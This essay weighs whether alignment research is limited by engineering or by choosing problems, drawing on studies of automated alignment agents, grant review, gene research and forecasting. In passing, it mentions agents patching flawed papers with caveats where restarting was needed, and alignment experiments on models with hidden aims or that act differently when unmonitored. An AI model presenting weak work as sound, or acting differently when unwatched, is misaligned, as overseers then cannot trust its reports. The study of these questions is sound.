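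The agents made steady progress on all ten failures. The top method for each beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues paid 28 researchers to propose their own methods. The researchers had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and produced 30 ideas, covering seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers closed 20%.

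Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, mainly because the researchers never saw how their ideas performed. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. A researcher told that her method had ruined the model's arithmetic might have fixed it in an afternoon. The agents could try about 150 methods and keep the best, which also exaggerates their result. If random variation typically moved each score by 3 points, the best of 150 equally good methods would look about 8 points better than it was. The gap on deception is far too large for this to explain. Chen and colleagues add that researchers at leading laboratories, with more time and more at stake, might have had stronger ideas.

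Chen and colleagues gave 30 new runs one human idea each, told the agents to implement it faithfully before trying anything else, and compared these runs with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, a result that is harder to explain away. It counts against the view that people who can pick a promising method are scarce, at least when anyone can score the method half an hour later.

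The paper provides little evidence about people who can pick a problem, because researchers had already decided that these ten failures mattered and had chosen and validated the benchmarks. Those choices had a large effect, since agents that worked on only one benchmark made improvements that didn't generalise. Chen and colleagues also point out that agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. All ten failures are legible in Wei Dai's sense. The paper was first titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and the current title, which has "well-characterized" instead of "reliably", describes the result better.

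An earlier project had the same division of labour. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Two researchers spent about a week on the problem and recovered 23% of the performance lost by not having correct answers to train on. The agents recovered 97% in 800 combined hours, at a compute cost of about $18,000. According to Anthropic, people still chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

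Wen and colleagues began the project because they had far more research directions they found exciting than researchers to work on them. If their judgment of their own backlog is right, cheap agents should soon produce a lot of useful alignment research, as the people who say engineers are scarce would predict.

### Two questions without a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model, Opus 4.8, on questions that had no score to improve. The researchers took the central question from each of two unpublished papers, so the agents could not look up the answer, and asked the original authors to review what the agents wrote. One question was about the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt. The other, which has little to do with alignment, was how to detect that a table of data differs from the data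 a model was built for. The agents had six days, $3,000 for model use, and separate credits for graphics processors.

Both papers failed. On a scale of 1 to 6, the authors gave the personas paper a 2 and the other a 1.

The engineering went well. The agents ran hundreds of experiments, and one agent repaired four rented machines that kept crashing. People had to fix a bug in the software that ran the agents, but nobody helped with the research code. Before the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed twelve collaborators. Eleven answered the question about errors, and nine of them expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

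Most of the serious faults were in judgment. Both agents started with reasonable hypotheses, similar to the authors' own early ideas, but abandoned the best ones after weak tests on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets. The personas agent had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within fourteen hours and then argued that no detector of the desired kind could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The agents' AI reviewers found many of the same problems as the human reviewers and never recommended acceptance during the agents' own review process. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they should have started again.

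Some of the faults were closer to poor execution, and fixing them would not have saved either paper. Both papers broke the conference's nine-page limit and were very hard to follow, and the personas paper had no figures in its main text. Each agent left more than half of its model budget unspent. A later run with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days but still ran experiments that were too small and found nothing new.

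So the agents lacked research taste in Neel Nanda's broad sense. They didn't know when a test was too weak to justify dropping an idea, or which criticism was fatal. Kirgis and colleagues can't say whether the agents also lacked the ability to choose problems, because people had already chosen both questions. The agents would have needed a human colleague closer to what MATS calls an Iterator than to someone who creates new agendas.

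Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. One reviewer, David Africa, had forecast in March that AI would automate strategic judgment last. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The assignment may also have contributed to the result, because the agents had to produce a paper and could not report failure. But the reviewers' main complaints were specific, and the agents' own AI reviewers had already made many of them.

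The work wasn't entirely wasted. The personas agent found that training a model only on the style of misaligned answers did not lead to the broad misbehaviour seen in emergent misalignment, which its reviewers thought was potentially interesting. If agents can produce incidental findings like this for a few thousand dollars each, a laboratory could collect many, but somebody would then have to notice which ones mattered.

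In both studies, Opus 4.8 could write the code and propose sensible methods. When its work was scored, an agent with a bad idea found out within the hour and tried another. When there was no score, the agent had to decide for itself whether the idea or the test had failed, and it decided badly. Much of the disagreement over alignment concerns work without a score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research on such tasks could look convincing and still contain critical errors that neither people nor agents notice. The authors who reviewed the papers for Kirgis and colleagues had spent months on the same questions, and the errors in those papers were fairly crude, so more persuasive papers would have needed better reviewers.

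### More code and a few more releases

Software development as a whole gives a much larger sample. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, along with records of the AI tools they used. The estimated increase in coding activity rose from 40% with autocomplete to 140% with agents that work alongside a programmer and 180% with autonomous agents. But according to MIT Sloan, this led to only 50% more projects and 30% more releases. The drop is steeper when measured from lines of code. For agents that work alongside a programmer, IT Brew gives increases of 741% in lines of code, 65% in proposed changes and 20% in releases.

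Demirer and colleagues explain this by human bottlenecks later in the process, and estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25. This number describes how easily one input can replace the other. It is 1 in the square-root formula, and 0 when every project needs a fixed team. If A is AI effort, H is human effort and the two have equal weight, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

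output = [(A⁻³ + H⁻³) / 2]^(−1/3).

Starting from equal amounts of each, doubling the AI effort raises output by about 21%, and no further increase in AI effort can bring the total gain above 26%. The equal weights are only an illustration, but the example shows how an enormous increase in coding could produce a modest increase in finished work.

If alignment research is anything like this, it should produce many more experiments but only somewhat more findings. People who say problem selection is scarce predict the same pattern, but the human effort in these figures also includes reviewing code, testing it and agreeing on a release, so a team may be held up by a three-week security review rather than by a lack of taste.

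Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, where the number of new apps rose moderately but total usage didn't rise. Usage is a better proxy for value than the number of releases, but people have only so many hours a day to spend on apps, so total usage could stay flat even if the apps got better. By contrast, a field can use a good new alignment result without giving up an old one, as long as somebody has time to read it.

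### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures from inside an AI company. Nearly all of them are self-reported, and they cover its AI research in general, with no separate count of useful alignment findings.

By the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer at Anthropic was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with the company's Mythos Preview model as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. Such surveys deserve caution. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and thought the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Its reasons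 included the small sample, the framing of the questions, and earlier research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to similar questions.

As Claude wrote more code at Anthropic, human review became a new bottleneck. Staff also came up with far more ideas, tools and projects than the company could pursue. This fits Ryan Kidd's report that laboratories have more ideas than they can carry out, even now that carrying them out is much easier. A shortage of ideas is therefore unlikely to explain slow progress, but having too many increases the need for people who can tell which ones to drop. Anthropic says that people's remaining advantage, for now, is in judging which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach.

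That advantage may be shrinking. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a detour, showed models the work up to that point, and asked them what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared their answers with the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. But these moments were chosen because the researcher could have done better. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move had been strong, models won only about 20% of the time. Like the study by Kirgis and colleagues, this test measures taste within a project, and a model could do well on it without being able to judge whether the project was worth starting.

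In September, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, this means Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint puts the share at less than 1% in February, while The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives 1% in March. At the next and highest level on the scale, an AI system identifies the problem itself, works out what to do about it, and builds, tests and deploys a solution without human involvement. Claude had not reached that level in any of the work Anthropic measured.

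Such a percentage depends heavily on how one divides the work into tasks. Epoch AI, the research organisation that developed the scale, has a separate list of more than sixty tasks involved in AI research. If an index weighted exactly sixty tasks equally, and one of them was choosing the question, an AI system could lead the other 59 and score 98% while people still made the decision that the rest depended on.

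In July, Anthropic judged that another model, Claude Opus 5, was not close to substituting for the company's research scientists and engineers, and did not cross the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. This suggests that automation had not yet transformed the pace of research, as one would expect if AI and human effort are hard to substitute for each other. But the assessment covers one model, and Anthropic was judging its own product.

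Computing power is also a constraint, separate from research taste and engineering skill. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work. For research carried out by AI, the share was about 12%. The Business Times reports that these figures are conservative, because work that helped safety and capability equally counted as capability. Even so, an alignment team with good questions and plenty of coding agents may have to wait for processors.

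### Whether the bottleneck has moved

Even a much better count of findings would not settle the older dispute, because making engineering more plentiful can replace a shortage of engineers with a shortage of project leads. Suppose that in 2021 the field had 10 people who could lead a project and 20 engineers, and that each project needed one lead and four engineers. It could staff five projects and would be short of engineers, as Andy Jones of Anthropic said the actual field was at the time. Now suppose agents multiply the engineering by eight. The field can staff ten projects, with the equivalent of 120 engineers to spare, but is now short of leads.

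Output in this example has only doubled while engineering has grown eightfold. Good leads were not the bottleneck in 2021, though someone looking at those two numbers would probably conclude that they had been all along. So the people MATS interviewed in late 2025 could be right that Connectors would become more valuable as AI took over daily experimental work, without Jones having been wrong.

Cheap trials may also reduce the need for judgment. Chen and colleagues paid researchers $150 an hour, so an idea that took the full eight hours cost $1,200. Five agents, at about $4 an hour each, took 6.4 hours on average to beat the best human idea, for a total of about $130, excluding processors and the literature review. Anyone with $1,200 and a trustworthy way to score ideas would do better to spend the money on the agents' search.

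The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could also afford more trials, but they stopped with most of their money left. A laboratory could force them to continue, but without a score, a person would have to read what they produced. Judging 150 attempts at two hours each would take seven and a half working weeks, and a colleague with good taste might have been able to say at the start which five to run.

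## Whether good problem choice can be recognised in advance

A colleague can pick the right five attempts out of 150 only if good research questions look different from bad ones before anyone has worked on them. If they don't, choosing well is a matter of luck, and it makes little sense to say that people who can do it are scarce. In that case, a laboratory could not hire for research taste or teach it, and would do better to spend the money on running more experiments.

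Even weak foresight can be useful, though. Suppose a funder receives 100 proposals, of which 10 would turn out to be valuable, and can fund 20. If it chooses at random, it will fund two of the valuable ones on average. Now suppose its reviewers, given one valuable proposal and one worthless one, prefer the valuable one 55% of the time. If their ratings of each kind follow bell curves with the same spread, the funder will get about 2.5 valuable projects on average. Reviewers who are right 75% of the time would raise that to about five.

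The funder could also get 2.5 valuable projects by funding 25 at random, so using the weaker reviewers is worth as much as funding five extra projects. They are worth using only if reviewing a proposal costs less than a twentieth as much as carrying one out. For a project that takes one person six months, the limit is a little over a week's work per proposal. If coding agents made the project much cheaper, even a day of review might be too expensive.

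Baig and colleagues measured how often alignment researchers agree about proposals, but did not measure how often their judgements are right. Evidence on the accuracy of such judgements, and on whether researchers crowd around easy problems, comes mostly from other fields.

### Rubies and diamonds

*The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) used an online game to show that accurate information can lead a whole group to search in the wrong place. The 180 participants played in groups of five. Each group faced five mountains, and each mountain hid a topaz (60% probability), a ruby (20%) or a diamond (20%). In one version, these were worth 1, 6 and 11. The players took turns to choose a mountain, saw what everyone had found, and then chose again. Any number of players could choose the same mountain, and each received the gem's full value.

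In some rounds, the researchers revealed one gem before play began. Revealing a diamond helped groups a great deal, and revealing a topaz made no measurable difference. But revealing a ruby made groups do worse than revealing nothing. Their earnings fell by about 5%, and the share of hidden mountains they explored fell by 38.6 percentage points. In rounds with a diamond, their chance of finding it fell by 56%.

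In an example from the paper, gems are worth 0, 6 or 15, with probabilities of 70%, 10% and 20%, and everyone knows where to find a 6. A player who takes the 6 in both rounds earns 12. If she tries a hidden mountain first, she can expect 3.6 from it and 7.8 in the second round, when she will either have found a 15 or go back to the 6. The total is 11.4, so she takes the 6. But her search would have been worth 1.8 on average to each of the other four players, who could have followed her to a 15. Her choice therefore gains her 0.6 on average but leaves the group as a whole 6.6 worse off.

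When an alignment team publishes a method that works moderately well, other teams can publish papers extending it. A team that tries something new and fails is the only one to lose time and effort, although its success would have helped everyone. In this game, no one avoids a problem because it is hard. The mechanism also differs from the one John Wentworth describes, in which funders keep the researchers who have results, though the two could operate together.

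The effect weakened when players had to compete. If a mountain paid out to only three players, revealing a ruby no longer reduced earnings, although groups still explored less. If it paid out to only one, the effect disappeared. So a field that gives nearly all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first should have less streetlighting, though it may have more rushed work.

Taking the known gem can also be the right decision for the group. If the chance of a 15 in the example falls from 20% to 5%, and zeros become more common instead, the group earns most when everyone takes the 6. This is close to what Wentworth's critics say about easy alignment problems, and we can't tell from the game which version better describes alignment research. The players also knew that diamonds were worth more than rubies and could tell them apart, whereas an alignment researcher may not know how valuable her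 find is.

### Genes that are easy to study

Hoelzemann and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the search for genes that cause human diseases. They used a database that scores the evidence linking each gene to each disease, and classified the links as weak, moderate or strong. They compared diseases whose strongest link before 2000 was moderate with diseases that had only weak links.

One example is Tangier disease, which causes extremely low levels of HDL cholesterol. In 1982 a study found a moderate link to a gene called APOA1, and researchers concentrated on that gene. Mutations in another gene, ABCA1, cause the disease, but nobody discovered this until 1999. For Gardner syndrome, an inherited disease of the colon, early work found only weak leads. Researchers searched more widely and found the right gene in 1991, although a similar number of papers had been published on each disease.

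Across thousands of diseases, those with a moderate early lead were less likely to get a strong lead later. Hoelzemann and colleagues put this effect at 16 percentage points, with a delay of 2.8 years, in their abstract and introduction, but at 11 points and 1.7 years in their main results section. The effect was largest for diseases that few scientists studied and disappeared for those that many studied, which fits the results of the game.

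Diseases with moderate early leads might differ from the others in some hidden way. To address this, the researchers used a tendency among scientists to start with genes that people share with mice, because experiments on mice are cheaper. For some diseases, an unusually large proportion of these genes happen to be moderate leads. The researchers treated differences in this proportion as close to accidental, and found the same pattern when they relied only on those differences. A remaining weakness is that the database score partly reflects how many sources support a link, so a gene can look like a stronger lead because more people have studied it. However, the scores do rise with patents and approved drugs.

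This kind of convenience influences the whole field. In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018) tried to predict how many papers scientists had published on each human gene. Of the 430 physical, chemical and biological features they began with, 15 provided most of the predictive power. These included the gene's length and the amount of its protein in cells, which affect how easily scientists can study the gene with traditional methods. The rank correlation between predicted and actual numbers of papers was 0.64, where 1 would be a perfect match. It rose to 0.87 when they added the number of papers on related genes in laboratory animals and other organisms.

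Earlier research also influenced which genes scientists studied later. The 16% of genes that scientists had reported on by 1991 accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015. Even in grant programmes meant for exploratory or innovative research, 5% of genes accounted for half the publications.

The popular genes are to some extent the important ones, which makes this pattern less worrying. The most-studied genes were about three to five times as likely to show signs of importance, such as an association with human traits in genome-wide surveys. But they received about 13 times as much attention as the least-studied genes. Attention doesn't have to be proportional to importance, since it can make sense to finish work on the best candidate before starting on the next. Still, it is hard to see why a gene's length should matter so much if researchers chose on importance alone.

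According to *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, experiments that measure thousands of genes at once often produce hits on little-studied ones, but scientists leave these out when they summarise and write up their results. *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* reports similar neglect during the pandemic, though the importance of the ignored genes was not yet known. This resembles the behaviour of Wentworth's Carol, who glimpses the real problem and goes back to something easier. The scientists may instead omit these genes because they have little to write about a gene that nobody has described. Stoeger and colleagues also warn that work on such genes could be risky for a junior scientist's career.

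Geneticists can measure how much they favour genes that are easy to study over genes that matter, because a survey of the whole genome tests every gene without anyone first deciding which ones are interesting. Alignment researchers have no comparable survey of problems. They can count how many people work on debate or interpretability, but they have no independent measure of how important each area is.

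### What grant reviewers can foresee

The largest body of evidence on expert foresight comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds biomedical research. Its expert panels score each proposal. An analysis of more than 130,000 grants awarded between 1980 and 2008 found that those with better scores led to more papers and citations.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, objected that many of these grants had scores too poor to win funding today. They reanalysed the 102,740 grants with a percentile of 20 or better and found that the score explained only about 1% of the variation in citations. In a random pair with one grant from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant had the better score about 54% of the time. Of the grants with a perfect score of zero, 17%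 produced no citations.

These figures may understate how useful the panels are to a funder that makes thousands of decisions. In the same data, a score one percentile point better went with 9.6 more citations on average. That is a difference of about 96 citations between a grant at the 5th percentile and one at the 15th, in a group where the median grant received about 128. Citations vary so much between grants that even a difference of this size is nearly impossible to see in any single case. Fang and colleagues point out that some of the difference may come from changes in citation habits and funding over the years. But the earlier analysis, which compared grants from the same field and year and adjusted for each applicant's record, still found about 15% fewer citations for a score ten points worse.

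Both analyses cover only grants that NIH funded, so they can't show how well the panels recognise hopeless proposals. Fang and colleagues say people generally agree that reviewers can separate sound proposals from seriously flawed ones. They suggest that panels could identify the best 20% and choose among those by lottery, as New Zealand's Health Research Council does for one type of grant. The related article *Research Funding* argues for such a system. The system would still need experts to exclude bad proposals, but would rely on trying things out to find the best of the rest.

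Other funders have had similar experiences. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (2026) calls the evidence mixed and cites a review of 105 studies, which concluded that grant reviewers' judgements are at best a weak predictor of later performance. The best-documented effect of grant review was a bias against innovative work. The paper also cites a study in which discussion increased agreement within panels but reduced it between them. This is another reason for caution about the 77% agreement that Baig and colleagues found among alignment researchers after discussion.

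Citations are also a poor measure of importance to alignment. Anthropic's 2023 paper on sparse autoencoders would count as a great success by citations, whether or not the tool helped make AI safe. Work on Wei Dai's illegible problems would probably get few citations at first. A panel that predicted citations perfectly might therefore steer alignment researchers away from some of the problems Dai considers most important.

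### Ideas before and after the experiment

Grant reviewers judge the applicant as well as the idea, and a strong team may rescue a weak proposal. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, separated the two by giving people ideas that weren't their own. They randomly assigned each of 43 experienced researchers one idea for a new way of prompting language models. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated the other 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying out their idea and wrote a short paper about it. Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from.

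Reviewers in an earlier study had rated the same ideas from 1 to 10 before anyone tried them. They gave the AI-generated ideas an average of 6.0 for expected effectiveness, compared with 4.8 for the human ideas. After the experiments, the AI-generated ideas scored 4.1 and the human ideas still scored 4.8. With so few projects, chance could easily explain this final gap, but it could not easily explain why the scores of the AI-generated ideas fell so much more.

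If experts can recognise a good idea in advance, the ideas they rate highly before they are tried should also do well afterwards. For the human ideas, the correlation between overall scores before and after they were tried was only 0.16 (reported in an appendix), which is roughly equivalent to picking the better of two ideas 55% of the time. For effectiveness scores, it was 0.02. The reviewers had correctly judged how well the human ideas would work on average, but could barely predict which ones would work. Among the AI-generated ideas, those that reviewers had found most exciting tended to do slightly worse.

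Nineteen ideas are too few to measure a correlation precisely. The true correlation for overall scores could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6, and 0.6 would represent useful foresight. The two sets of ratings also came from different groups of reviewers, who would have disagreed somewhat even about the same finished paper. That disagreement would make the reviewers' foresight look weaker than it was.

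The reviewers' comments suggest why they found the task hard. One wrote that a proposal was "pretty hard to predict" and would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded. Others praised features that researchers later dropped to save time and money. For example, reviewers liked a plan to have native speakers judge a model's answers, but the researcher who received the idea used a language model instead. A later reviewer then complained that without human judges it was hard to tell whether the answers had improved. Researchers dropped human evaluation in this way from six of the AI-generated ideas, but excluding those ideas didn't change the main findings.

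The rules also prevented people from using some of their taste. They could change datasets and other experimental details, but couldn't substantially change the method. In ordinary research, someone with good taste in Neel Nanda's broad sense might have noticed in the second week that the method was failing and tried another. Si and colleagues therefore tested whether people can judge a fixed plan, which is only part of choosing and running a project well. They measured success by reviewers' opinions of short papers about prompting. Only six of the 43 projects concerned safety, and no one checked whether any of the results mattered later.

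### Which of two methods will win

Benchmarks are a less noisy measure of success than reviewers' opinions. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave 25 experts in natural language processing research descriptions of pairs of methods that researchers had already compared, such as two ways to jailbreak a model. They asked the experts which method in each pair had won on more benchmarks. Five experts were assigned to each of five topics. Together, the experts judged 45 pairs.

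The majority view of the five experts was right on 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9%, about what guessing would give. Wen and colleagues also scored only the best-performing expert on each topic, which gave 60%, but they picked those experts after seeing who had answered correctly. If five people had tossed coins on each topic, the best of them would have scored roughly 69%, so the 60% is no evidence that any of the experts had foresight.

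The experts agreed with the majority of their own five-member group 75% of the time, compared with about 69% if every member had tossed a coin. Most of the experts seem to have been guessing, and there is little sign that they shared a mistaken theory. Their one characteristic mistake was to favour mathematically complex methods that had failed.

This was a harsh test. Wen and colleagues describe the 45 pairs as a challenging subset, and the experts spent only about nine minutes on each. Both methods in a pair came from the same published paper, so the obviously hopeless ones had probably been dropped already. A researcher choosing her next project can read for a week, ask colleagues and run a small pilot.

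The paper's results with GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, are more encouraging. The model was right about half the time before Wen and colleagues trained it on 6,000 past pairs with known results and gave it a tool for finding relevant papers. It then scored 77% on all 1,585 test pairs and 64.4% on the experts' 45. On 33 comparisons from unpublished research it scored 63.6%, although someone guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. The descriptions therefore contained information about which method would win, and the experts had failed to use it. Wen and colleagues tried to rule out superficial clues, but say they can't be sure they succeeded. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports similar results using leaderboards, where small trained models did at least as well as much larger ones. That paper has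 not yet shown how much such forecasts help anyone choose what to work on.

This supports the view that taste depends on feedback, because the model became good at the task after thousands of examples with known answers, far more than any researcher gets from her own projects. It also suggests that predicting which methods will work could become easy. But nobody has 6,000 past alignment problems labelled by whether solving them made advanced AI safer, so a model can't yet be trained in the same way to choose problems.

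### Working and mattering

An expert who predicts that a method will win on a benchmark is predicting only that it will work. To choose a problem well, she also has to predict that the answer will matter. DeepMind's improved sparse autoencoders worked, but the improvement mattered less than the team had hoped. A failed experiment can also matter. For example, a well-run test that found no sign of hidden aims in a model could be valuable if a developer had been about to spend a year looking for them.

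Suppose a researcher wants to test whether a model behaves differently when it has evidence that nobody is monitoring it. Her experiment costs 2 units and has a 10% chance of revealing a serious problem, in which case delaying the model's release would prevent 100 units of harm. If the developer would delay, the experiment is worth 10 units on average, five times its cost. If the developer would release the model anyway and nobody else would act on the result, the experiment is worth nothing, however likely the problem is. A colleague who could predict the result perfectly still wouldn't know whether anyone would act on it. If everybody trusted his prediction, there would be no need to run the experiment.

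Most of the evidence on foresight concerns whether people can predict that an idea will work, rather than whether it is worth pursuing. Wen and colleagues did not ask their experts whether a better jailbreak was worth having. Si and colleagues asked reviewers how influential an idea might be, but could compare the answers only with the opinions other reviewers gave a few months later. Citations are a slightly better measure of whether a problem was worth choosing, because they show that other scientists found a use for the paper.

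The gene study probably comes closest to measuring importance. Scientists gave more attention to genes that independent surveys also identified, which suggests that as a group they have some sense of what matters. But some of that attention may have come after the surveys rather than before them. Biologists also learn within a few decades whether a gene causes a disease, while alignment researchers can't count on a similar check.

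The results on methods suggest that a laboratory will struggle to hire someone who can predict which of two sensible experiments will succeed. Once experts have discarded the bad options, they seem to do little better than chance at ranking the rest, so a laboratory that can score results quickly should usually try several. Most of the value of expert judgement may lie in discarding the bad options. If half of the 100 proposals in the earlier example were obviously hopeless and reviewers removed them, a funder choosing 20 at random from the remaining 50 could expect four valuable projects instead of two.

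Running more experiments helps much less with deciding what matters. Somebody has to judge that beforehand, and these studies don't show whether anyone is good at it. People who say problem selection is the bottleneck are therefore right that experiments can't easily replace it, but they haven't yet shown that the people they want to hire are better at it than others.

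## Tests that could settle the claim

Those who think problem selection is the bottleneck need to show, with a comparison their opponents would accept, that the people they want to hire choose better problems. At least four tests could provide such a comparison, and the two sides should expect different results from each.

| Test | If good problem choice is scarcer | If engineering is scarcer | How it could mislead |
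|---|---|---|---|
| A fellowship gives each project an adviser or an engineer at random | Projects with an adviser matter more often | Projects with an engineer matter more often | Graders may favour one camp's kind of work |
| Researchers forecast which projects will matter | A few people do much better than the rest, repeatedly | Most experienced researchers do about equally well | Forecasts that leak can attract money to the favourites |
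| Research leads trade engineers for an agenda-setter | They would give up many engineers for one | They would give up few or none | Leads who already have an agenda don't need another |
| Somebody compares vacancy times and pay | Agenda-setting posts stay open longer and their relative pay rises | Engineering posts do | Employers fill many posts without advertising |

### An engineer or an adviser, by lottery

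A fellowship could test the claim by accepting 100 people who each have a broad interest, such as detecting deception, but no fixed project. Half would get a senior adviser, who helps them choose a question and can tell them to change it later. The other half would choose their own questions and get an experienced engineer to help build and debug the experiments. The fellowship would assign people to the two groups at random, because otherwise the strongest fellows might attract the best advisers. Three years later, graders who don't know which help each fellow got would judge which projects turned out to be important.

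One cohort would not be enough. Suppose 10% of projects in one group turn out to be important and 20% in the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 − 0.1)² = 196 projects.

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The middle bracket reflects how much luck affects the results in each group. Two groups of 196 make 392 projects, or roughly four cohorts of 100.

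This assumes that one kind of help produces twice the success rate of the other. If the rates were 10% and 15%, each group would need about 680 projects. The programme might also want a third group with no extra help, to learn whether either kind is worth having. Even for the larger effect, that would bring the total to nearly six cohorts. Each group would also need more projects, about 285 instead of 196, if each adviser or engineer worked with ten fellows whose results had a correlation of only 0.05.

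The programme also has to decide whether to match the engineering help and advice it gives fellows by hours or by cost. Matching by hours comes closer to testing which input is the bottleneck, but matching by cost is more useful to a funder, who might be able to buy four days of an engineer's time for the price of one day of an adviser's.

Si and colleagues used a similar design, with ideas assigned at random. Their reviewers saw the code as well as the paper, and scored code quality and faithfulness to the assigned idea separately. A fellowship should copy this review process to help show whether a project failed because of its question or its execution. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) attributes the steep fall in the AI-generated ideas' scores to the ideas themselves, because the researchers changed about three experimental details per project but none of the proposed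 algorithms. In the fellowship, though, advisers would have to be free to change the question, because that is their role.

The practical obstacles seem manageable. A funder that already draws lots among good proposals, such as New Zealand's Health Research Council, could use a second draw to assign the help. Some of the advisers could come from the hundred or more capable mentors whom MATS has turned away. But the results might not apply to established laboratories, because beginners probably need advice more than a team led by Rohin Shah does. A fellowship of a few months may also be too short, since employers told MATS that three-month projects often don't distinguish independent researchers from people who execute well under close supervision. The trial would also measure only what is scarce today, which may differ from what was scarce in 2021 because every fellow can now use coding agents.

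### Sealed forecasts

Existing studies of foresight mostly measured how well people predict whether an idea will work. In a better test, researchers would estimate, before each project starts, the probability that it will work and the probability that the answer will matter if it does. Their forecasts would stay secret until a panel had graded the projects.

The usual way to score such forecasts is to count a project that mattered as 1 and any other as 0, square the difference between each probability and outcome, and average the squares. Lower scores are better. Suppose 10 out of 100 projects matter. Someone who gives every project a 10% chance scores 0.09. A better forecaster gives 15 projects a 40% chance and the other 85 a 5% chance. If 6 of the 15 and 4 of the 85 matter, she scores 0.074.

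With 30 forecasters, somebody will probably score well by luck, so the organisers should give everyone a second batch of projects. If the same few people lead both times, good judgement is rare and other people can identify it. If nearly everyone beats the 0.09, good judgement isn't scarce. If nobody does, a laboratory has little reason to pay extra for it.

Baig and colleagues started their benchmark with 93 proposals that researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute had pitched to fellows. Each project was meant to take one or two people four months, with up to $15,000 a month for computing. Forecasters could judge a list like this before fellows chose from it. However, fellows would carry out only some of the proposals, probably the ones that looked most promising, so nobody would learn whether the forecasters were right about the rest. Assigning proposals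 at random would solve this, but some fellows would have to work on projects they don't believe in.

Recognising a good question on a list is also different from thinking of one. A forecaster could score very well without ever having an original idea, and the test would leave out important questions that no one had proposed.

### Who decides what mattered?

Both the fellowship and the forecasts need graders who agree about what is important, and in a preparadigmatic field they may not. Baig and colleagues recruited ten researchers who did empirical safety work. When the researchers scored proposals separately, they agreed about which of two was better only 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. Agreement rose to 68% after they discussed their differences in pairs, but only for judgements they felt strongly confident about. It reached 83% when the two scores also had to differ by at least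 two points out of five, but that left just 18 of 58 comparisons.

Baig and colleagues also looked at why people had disagreed. In 37% of cases, the cause was a problem that better writing or more careful reading might fix, such as a misread proposal or an earlier paper that one person didn't know about. Another 23% of disagreements came from different expectations about how techniques or future AI systems would behave, and 21% from different ways of weighing importance, novelty and the chance of success. Graders who see finished projects will know whether the experiments worked, but they may still disagree about whether the results will apply to systems that don't exist yet.

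Suppose the advisers in the fellowship persuade half of their fellows to do theory, while all the fellows with engineers do experiments, and each group completes 200 projects. A panel of experimentalists that considers 20% of experimental projects and 5% of theoretical ones important will count 40 important projects in the engineering group and 25 in the adviser group. A panel of theorists with the opposite preferences will count 10 in the engineering group and 25 in the adviser group. Both differences are statistically significant, so each camp could publish evidence for its own view even if neither kind of help had improved any project.

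The organisers could require a project to satisfy panels from both camps. This would prevent either camp from rewarding its own work, but if the two panels judge independently in this example, only 1% of projects would pass, or about two in each group. Detecting an increase from 1% to 2% would take more than 2,300 projects per group. The method would also reject work that only one camp understands, which might include work on the illegible problems that worry Wei Dai. Averaging the panels' scores would keep more projects, but the result would depend on how many seats each camp got.

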